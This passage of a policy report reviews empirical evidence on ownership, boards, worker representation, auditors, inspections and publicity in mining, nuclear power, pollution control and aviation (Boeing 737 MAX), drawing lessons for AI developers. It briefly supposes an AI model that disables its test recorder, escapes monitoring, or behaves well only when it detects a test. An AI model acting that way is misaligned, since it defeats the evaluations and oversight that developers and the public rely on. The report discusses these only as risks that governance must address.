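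Gilje and Wittry compared each mine with itself before and after the change, so its geology and mining method cannot explain the result. They also found no trend towards danger before it. But listed companies chose which mines to buy, and may have picked those they expected to push harder. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and deaths are so rare that a few accidents could greatly affect the estimate.

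### Nuclear reactors sold to profit-seeking companies

Evidence from American nuclear reactors seems to contradict the evidence from coal mines. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned the country's commercial reactors and charged prices based on their costs. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the reactors to companies that earned the market price. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with the rest and found that safety had improved at those sold, although some policymakers had feared that the buyers would neglect it. She measured safety by unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The reactors that were sold also generated more electricity.

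Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor became very expensive. Nuclear fuel is cheap, so a reactor selling at the market price makes a large profit for every hour it runs. A malfunction that shuts it down costs the owner that profit as well as the repair. A utility that could charge customers for its costs had less reason to worry about shutdowns. Like the coal companies, the new owners wanted more output, but getting it from a reactor required careful maintenance.

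The improvement itself is doubtful. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they regarded as problems in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, they could no longer distinguish it from chance. Hausman (2019) responded in a published comment. Lei and Tsai's results do not indicate that safety got worse, but there were so few malfunctions to count that a moderate change in either direction could go unnoticed.

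A state might also make other reforms at about the same time as a reactor was sold. Berthelemy and Söderberg argue in *Measuring the effect of government interventions* that a study including only one reform cannot show which was responsible for a change. They separate the effect of the sales from that of opening wholesale markets, and attribute an increase in the share of time reactors were available to the sales, but they do not measure safety.

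Hausman's caveats matter more for AI than the statistical dispute does. Nobody can directly measure the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, so she assumes that it rises and falls with smaller failures. The law limits an owner's liability for a catastrophe, so profit alone gives too little reason to prevent one. The profit incentive also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Otherwise, a fault that did not itself stop the reactor would cost the owner nothing until it caused an accident. An owner expecting to close a plant soon might also skip repairs because it would have few future profits to protect.

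On this view, the reactor and coal mine findings are consistent. Listed coal companies took more of the risks that rarely cost them anything, while reactor owners avoided faults that cost them money at once. By the same reasoning, a profit-seeking AI developer should work hard to prevent failures that take its service offline or drive away customers. The flaw in the recorder example does neither unless someone outside the company can find it and stop the release.

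### Companies controlled by foundations

None of these owners closely resembles a mission guardian. The nearest established parallel is the industrial foundation, a nonprofit body that controls a business, often because the founder gave it the shares. Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others and found that the foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

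Lower borrowing could help a company bear safety costs, if Cohn and Wardlaw are right about debt. But linking foundation ownership to safety this way takes two steps of inference, because Thomsen and colleagues measured patience, not accidents. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when it is already stable and profitable, in which case the foundation would get credit for strengths the company already had.

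Industrial foundations are also an imperfect parallel because they usually depend on dividends from their companies to pay for their charitable work. This gives them good reason to think decades ahead but less reason to accept a permanent loss for the sake of outsiders. The Danish companies therefore provide little evidence about whether a mission guardian would back a delay that never pays for itself.

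### Changes to the board

Evidence on directors themselves is more limited. The buyout study includes one test, because some new owners changed the board and others did not. Cohn and colleagues found no relation between the fall in injuries and a new chair, additional directors, or board seats for the investment firm's own executives. Injuries fell by less where the owners replaced the chief executive.

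This null result should lower expectations of what new directors can do alone, but it does not rule out an effect of independence. The added directors were not necessarily independent, and the investment firm's executives were not. Every company in the comparison also had a new owner with full control, who could change how the factories ran without changing the board. In interviews, executives often mentioned that the company had begun to collect and monitor more information after the buyout, sometimes about safety. Giving directors better information may have mattered more than changing the board's membership, though the researchers could not measure that across the whole sample.

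Comparing accident rates at companies with and without a board safety committee would not show whether the committee prevents accidents. A company may create one because it has just had a serious accident or because its work is unusually dangerous, and the committee would then appear to cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The effect of independent directors is hard to measure for a different reason. American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, which leaves few similar companies without such a majority for comparison. The analyst study offers only an indirect hint. If outside scrutiny matters most where internal governance is weak, good internal governance may have some of the same effect at other companies.

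### Worker directors in Germany

German law allows a much better comparison for worker directors. German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives, sets their pay and takes part in large decisions. Until August 1994, every new stock corporation had to give workers at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board. A reform then removed this duty for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Two similar companies could therefore have permanently different boards because one had registered a few months before the other.

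*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares corporations registered in the two years around the cutoff. It checks that founders did not rush or delay registration to choose their rules, and that companies on either side of the cutoff did not close at different rates afterwards. Selection is therefore a much smaller concern than in the buyout or coal studies.

Economists had long disagreed about the effects of worker directors. Some, as Jäger and colleagues explain, expected them to improve the flow of information and help each side trust the other's promises. Others expected them to use their position to win higher pay, and investors who anticipated this to put less money into the company. If the second group was right, a company with worker directors would be worse at accepting present costs for future gains.

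The results went against it. Wages were between 0.4% and 2.3% higher at companies with worker directors, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and those companies had more buildings and equipment, not less. In a summary for general readers, Jäger and colleagues say long-term capital was 40% to 50% higher, while the paper's abstract says only that worker directors "if anything" increase investment. The National Bureau of Economic Research's account of the research, *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment*, adds that shareholders' profits did not appear to fall and that the companies could still raise outside finance.

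The researchers did not measure accidents, and more equipment does not necessarily mean more safety. The companies were mostly small, and Germany has strong unions and elected works councils, which represent employees inside each workplace and have a say on safety. Worker directors may do more, or less, in a country without these institutions. The study does counter one objection to worker representation at an AI developer, that it would make the company neglect its future or scare away investors.

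### Whether a minority of seats gives workers power

The lack of a wage effect suggests that holding a third of board seats gives workers little power to impose a decision. Most workers want higher pay, but their directors did not obtain it even at companies where wages were flexible. The same directors would probably be unable to force a reluctant majority to accept a $600 million delay.

Worker directors have the same right to see the company's documents as any other board member, and many also sit on the works council. In interviews, those who did said that what they learned on the board gave them an advantage. German supervisory boards usually vote unanimously, which is hard to interpret because shareholders' directors may adjust a proposal to win the worker directors' support, or the worker directors may see that they will lose and go along with it. Jäger and colleagues note that in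 the first case, worker directors could have real influence without a majority.

Workers may gain more power when they hold more board seats. Jäger and colleagues cite research by Jan Svejnar on the German iron, steel and mining industries, which had to give workers half the seats from 1951. He found wages about 6% higher than in other industries, but the many other changes in German heavy industry in the 1950s weaken that comparison. A later study of large companies where workers have half the seats but shareholders can break a tie found only small effects on labour costs.

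American coal miners had more direct power. Under the United Mine Workers' agreement with mine operators, a union safety committee could shut down a hazardous section of a mine in extreme cases. It could also conduct its own inspections, accompany federal inspectors and train the miners. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size, geology and mining method. Union mines had 29% to 83% fewer deaths and 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries.

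Union mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz argues that union miners report minor injuries that non-union miners keep quiet about, whereas deaths and serious injuries such as a crushed hand are hard to conceal. This may also be why studies of the 1970s and 1980s, many of which relied on total injuries, found union mines no safer or even more dangerous.

The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. Unions were also not assigned to mines at random, so miners may have kept their union at mines that were safer for reasons missing from the records. Morantz could not separate the effect of the power to shut a section from the effects of the training and the extra inspections. Her results support the combination of these measures, which let the people who noticed a danger act on it.

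Legal protection can help workers who have no board seat and no union. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied American states that stopped employers from dismissing workers for reporting wrongdoing or claiming compensation for an injury. Injuries fell substantially after states adopted the rule, and the paper attributes 14% of the decline in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994 to its spread. Those states may also have been changing in other ways, but the result suggests that some employers had been avoiding the cost of injuries by silencing the people who could report them. An engineer who fears dismissal for describing the recorder test is in a similar position to those workers.

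### From injuries to AI accidents

These researchers could detect modest effects because injuries are common. At the injury rate in the buyout study, an average workplace had about 30 injuries a year before the buyout. Detecting a board's effect on AI catastrophes would take far more data, even if an independent board halved the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% for each model released. Researchers would need about 2,300 comparable releases with such a board and 2,300 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. They will never have that many releases, and nobody should want to wait for enough catastrophes to measure the effect.

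It is more practical to count lapses that come before an accident, as Gilje and Wittry did with mine violations and Hausman with reactor malfunctions. For AI developers, these might be skipped tests, models that escape monitoring, or releases that break the company's own safety framework. The method works only if such lapses make a catastrophe more likely. Fewer minor failures would offer little reassurance if the serious danger came from something else, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Mine inspectors also had decades of experience to help them judge how likely a violation was to kill someone, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI.

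The larger difference is that workplace injuries hurt a company's own employees, which costs it money through lost work, lawsuits and the higher pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was about 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. A patient owner therefore has a financial reason to prevent injuries, which is enough to explain the improvement after buyouts. Financial self-interest would not justify the two-month delay at a developer that bears only 20% of the harm, however patient its investors were.

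The evidence on worker representation has a similar gap. A miner on a union safety committee might have been the next person under an unsafe roof, and so had a strong reason to stop work when it looked dangerous. Staff at an AI developer may know as much about the danger, but most of the people at risk are elsewhere, and employees who own shares lose money when a release is late. Giving staff the miners' power to stop work would put the decision with people who understand the problem but would not suffer most from a mistake. No study in this section tests what happens when the public has that power.

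## Experiments on auditors, inspections and publicity

Researchers and regulators have assigned auditors and inspections to companies at random, which nobody can do with owners or boards. The most informative of these experiments took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

### Auditors who depend on the company they audit

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its water and air, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certification. But the factory picks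 and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to report favorable results. The same conflict can arise when AI developers pay their own assessors, or when Boeing's employees certify its aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many auditors were not taking the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost around 40,000. The researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat some of the measurements, and the colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limits, compared with the roughly 85% that auditors had reported.

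For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Many factories were well over the limit, but some were far below it, so the auditors also made a few clean factories look worse than they were. Writing down a number just under the limit is cheaper than taking a sample and is unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

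### Four changes made together

The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 factories kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a small profit.
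- They had the engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Each auditor's accuracy score was the average gap between the auditor's readings and the college's, with the gap for each pollutant divided by that pollutant's standard deviation (a measure of how much its readings vary). The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

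False passes fell by about 80%. Auditors in the control group overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 points under the new system. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each change contributed because they had too few factories to test the changes separately. Some of the changes would probably not work alone. If the fee rose but nobody repeated the measurements, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If colleges repeated the measurements but factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win contracts. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they could not afford the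 sampling.

The timing is some evidence that the bonus mattered. In the treatment group, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But the bonus began for the whole group at once, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements mattered. Auditors did not expect checks at control factories, but those who had recently had a reading checked at one reported more accurately at such factories afterwards. A regulator who copied only one of the four changes would have no good reason to expect an 80% improvement.

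### Whether the factories became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the treatment group, mainly because of cleaner water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty control factories, and limiting their influence reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

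Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who risked the heaviest penalties if an audit was accurate. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases. At less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate audits did little to reduce pollution at factories that expected no serious penalty. This supports the argument by Rosenbacke and colleagues that an AI audit changes a decision only if somebody with authority acts on it.

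Companies can also avoid an audit. About three in ten factories filed no report in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories in the control group deliberately didn't file.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves, so the experiment did not test whether factories would accept a compulsory charge. It also ended after two years, before factories had much time to find ways to influence the colleges.

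### What auditors notice and record

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified weeks earlier. Some could not escape because the emergency exits were locked. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) gives this example of a failed audit and examines what makes auditors record more or fewer problems. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

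| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken seven more training courses | About one more per audit |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team includes men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
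| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The auditors arrive unannounced | No clear difference |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, although each additional year made less difference than the one before.

The study was observational, and nobody repeated the inspections, so the researchers could not check which audits were right. But they compared each audit only with other audits of the same factory. The auditing company also said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that it sent its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

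The 8% effect of payment looks small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. This may be because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid probably had little opportunity to look for a lenient auditor. If so, choosing the auditor may give a company more influence than paying the fee does, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

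Short and colleagues recommend that auditing firms rotate their staff, because a newcomer may notice what a returning auditor overlooks. Duflo and colleagues point out that longer assignments may be better when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI developer's systems also take time to learn, so keeping an auditor who understands them might be worthwhile even if that auditor records 4% fewer problems.

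Recording a problem in an audit does not ensure that it gets fixed. In a separate paper on supplier audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when their auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially when both were true.

### Whether inspections damage businesses

California's workplace safety regulator chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random between 1996 and 2006, which made it possible to test companies' frequent objection that safety demands will reduce their sales or drive them out of business. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26% at the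 inspected companies relative to the others. The researchers counted compensation claims instead of using companies' own injury logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

The study found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed by 2006, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The best estimate for sales was an increase of 0.2%, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. Severe harm is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate loss.

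The comparison was also not fully random. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor rates the causal evidence as "moderate", because the researchers did not know which companies had been in the draw and had to find similar ones afterwards. The same team later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery among 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years. Chance alone would produce a result that large about 7% of the time. The estimate is probably too low, since inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years. Inspections again had no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

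In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate a 9% reduction over five years. They also calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

These results are evidence against the claim that any serious safety demand ruins companies, but they are less informative about the two-month delay. The California companies had an average of 34 employees, and the regulator asked them to correct particular hazards, not to stop selling their product. They also recovered some of their spending. Levine's figures imply that lower compensation costs alone saved an average inspected company about $6,600 a year. An AI developer that delays a release mostly to protect outsiders would recover a smaller share of what it spent.

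### Publicity and the company next door

In 2016 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they oversee. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) examined whether publicity about one violator could improve safety at workplaces that inspectors had not visited.

In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cut-off, set at $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cut-off publicly, so companies had no obvious way to aim for a penalty just below it. Where the cut-off was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty should be much like one with a $39,000 penalty, and their neighbours should be similar too, but only the first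 would normally prompt a press release. Johnson compared the neighbours of workplaces on either side of the cut-off to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being near a dangerous employer.

After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Inspections prompted by deaths and other serious accidents also became less common, so employers had probably made their workplaces safer and not just prepared for inspections. According to ProSales' *Study*, a trade-press report on the research, these workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

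Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative minimum of 40. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Employers improved only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not their own workers belonged to one. Johnson concludes that they feared workers would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that publicity works best when its readers can penalize an employer for unsafe conditions. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research, warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect.

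Staff at AI developers could apply similar pressure, though those who own shares may not want to publicise a danger. The public could apply it only if they learned of the problem, which is less likely while California keeps incident reports out of its public records.

Who may publish also matters. Before 2009, OSHA's regional offices set their own criteria, and some issued almost no press releases. A fixed cut-off for publication leaves an official less room to stay silent as a favour to a company or to avoid a dispute with it.

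### Hazards without an agreed measurement

A government could apply much of the Gujarat reform to AI developers. It could assign auditors, pay them from a charge on the whole industry, and send a second team to repeat part of their work. For the model that switches off its recorder, the second team could confirm which tests the developer had run and who had seen the results, since two competent auditors with the same records should agree on those facts.

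Two teams testing the same AI model might not agree about how dangerous it is. They might invent different tasks, and one might see the model disable the recorder while the other does not, even if both work carefully. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, measured known pollutants against legal limits. The engineering colleges used the same methods at the same outlets, typically about ten days later, so a consistent gap between the readings was good evidence of false reporting.

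Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that if a regulator cut auditors' pay whenever they disagreed with each other, the auditors would have a reason to run the same standard tests and ignore dangers those tests miss. The Gujarat bonus had the same limitation, since it rewarded accurate readings but not the advice on pollution control that auditors were also supposed to give.

Factories in both groups also knew the date of each audit in advance, so they could run their pollution controls properly just for that day. Surprise visits would prevent this, but they would not help with an AI model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

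Publicity is also more useful when other companies know what to look for. After OSHA penalised a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in 2009, the local newspaper reported that the plant lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. Any manager who read the article could check their own factory for the same faults. An AI developer that read about a rival's model disabling its recorder would learn of the danger, but might not know how to check its own models for it.

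## Case reports from aviation, nuclear power, oil and banking

Aircraft makers, nuclear plants, oil refineries and banks all work under kinds of oversight that people now propose for AI developers. After the worst failures in these industries, investigators read internal emails and questioned the people involved, so the reports often show who knew about a danger and who decided not to pay to remove it.

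### Boeing and the cost of simulator training

The safety cost at Boeing was simulator training for pilots. In 2011, hurrying to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus jet, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to the new version, the 737 MAX, without simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required that training. The discount would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

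The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

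MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator while being paid by Boeing. At least four of them knew about the 10-second test. The rules did not require them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did. In 2016 another representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted these concerns, which never reached the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

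The executives with the authority to pay for a safer design knew less about MCAS than some of their staff. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that the system used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had struggled with it. He did know the schedule, which managers tracked with a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight, Boeing gave him restricted stock to thank him for keeping to it. Boeing rewarded what it could easily measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

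In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned its general manager that schedule pressure was damaging quality. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would halt production over such problems. Pierson says the manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they already knew which system had failed when they read some 600,000 pages of records. In 2012, the 10-second test would have been harder to notice among engineers' other concerns. But it appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, so Boeing had more than one chance to act on it.

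Refusing to accept the cost of simulator training was also a poor decision for Boeing's shareholders. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months and then required the training anyway. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. Paying Southwest $400 million would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a grounding by a little over two percentage points. Accepting the training would have cost Boeing more than that payment, because some airlines might have bought from Airbus instead, but Boeing bore enough of the harm to have a strong financial reason for caution. The people counting the savings did not have the evidence about the danger, and this was a bigger problem than the harm falling on outsiders.

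### What Boeing's directors did not ask

Boeing's board was almost entirely independent by the stock exchange's standard, with the chief executive as the only executive member. It had no committee devoted to aircraft safety, and the risks its audit committee dealt with were mostly financial.

Pension funds that owned Boeing shares sued the directors on the company's behalf. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim, under a doctrine that can make directors liable for failing to set up or heed a system for monitoring a central risk. The complaint alleged that the board had no regular time for discussing safety and no procedure that required management to report on it. After the Lion Air crash, the directors allegedly relied on management's assurances and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem. A judge must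 assume at that stage that well-supported allegations are true, and the case settled before they were tested at trial.

Boeing recovered $237.5 million from the directors' insurers, according to the Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021). That is a large sum for this kind of lawsuit, but it deters directors less because their insurers paid it.

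The other terms changed how safety information reached the board. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the funds' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, lists them. Boeing agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate. It also agreed that its chief safety officer would report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, which it had created in 2019, after the crashes. For five years, an ombudsperson would hear employees' safety concerns, including complaints about interference with the staff who certified aircraft for the FAA. The ombudsperson reports to the chief safety officer, so employees' concerns still go through management.

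### Boeing after the settlement

In September 2023, 19 months after the judge approved the settlement, workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, to repair some rivets. They did not complete the required paperwork, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed, and the four bolts meant to hold it were missing. On 5 January 2024 it blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight at about 14,800 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, attributes the blowout to Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its factory workers. It also finds that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix a known, repeated problem with records of removed parts.

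By then Boeing had a safety committee, directors with relevant experience and a voluntary safety management system (a formal programme for finding and reducing hazards). The NTSB concluded that this system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident. The board reforms may have prevented other accidents, so this one does not prove that they achieved nothing. But they gave directors better access to what managers reported, and in this case the paperwork that should have alerted a manager did not exist.

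The reforms also left some of the old pressure in place. In February 2024 the FAA published the findings of an expert panel that had reviewed more than 4,000 pages and conducted over 250 interviews. The panel described a gap between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and said some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had made interference harder by reorganising the unit that certifies aircraft for the regulator. But managers could still retaliate through the rankings that decided salaries and furloughs, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the findings, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). The regulator accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation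 Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. The limit imposed the delay that Pierson had asked for in 2018, and the FAA could have set it at any time. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Boeing must still pass an FAA audit before it delivers aircraft from its new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). The US transport department's inspector general is now investigating how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers (airliners.de, *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

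### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American nuclear operators took a different approach after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Much the same had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but that reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set its own standards and check that every plant met them.

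Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. Some members work for INPO and others are on loan from rival plants, so they know what good maintenance looks like and which steps a tired crew might skip. The team watches people work, reports its findings to the plant's management and rates the plant from 1 to 5.

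In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the nuclear industry's chief executives met once a year behind closed doors, where INPO's president showed them every plant's score. An executive whose plant was near the bottom had to face the others, who knew that an accident there could ruin them too. The operators also jointly own an insurance company that requires INPO membership and partly bases its premiums on the ratings, so a plant can recover some of what it spends on maintenance through lower premiums.

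The operators accepted this scrutiny because they had seen how much one company's accident could cost the others. After Three Mile Island, the regulator temporarily closed other reactors from the same manufacturer and stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. American law also requires every operator in the country to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The contribution is now more than $150 million for each reactor an operator owns. Nuclear operators therefore had a reason to help each other avoid accidents, unlike companies in the racing model, which benefit from a rival's misfortune or are unharmed by it. Most nuclear operators were also local monopolies, so they could share their best methods without losing customers.

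INPO cannot close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania it criticised the management for years with little success. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner a severe letter blaming its senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees regards the case as showing INPO's influence, but INPO had much more influence once the regulator had closed the plant and each week of closure was costing the owner money.

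Sudden automatic reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the drop, but the regulator also tightened its rules over the same period, and operators had learned from Three Mile Island how much an accident could cost. As with the four changes in Gujarat, nobody can tell how much the peer reviews, ratings or insurance would have achieved alone.

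At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, neither two decades of peer review nor a regulator with full power to close the plant got the owner to give up a few weeks of electricity sales for an earlier inspection. In 2001 the regulator suspected that reactors of this type had cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel, and wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked to wait until refuelling in the spring, and they agreed on mid-February. Inspectors then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The regulator's own inspector general concluded that its staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

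INPO's critics object mostly to its secrecy. People who live near a nuclear plant or pay for its electricity cannot see its rating. The campaign group Public Citizen sued for access to INPO safety reports that the regulator held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. INPO argues that plant staff speak openly to visiting colleagues because their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Secrecy may produce franker reports, but it leaves the public unable to act when an operator ignores them, and the evidence that publicity improved safety near penalised workplaces suggests that this is a real loss.

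### BP and the wrong measure of safety

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a processing unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

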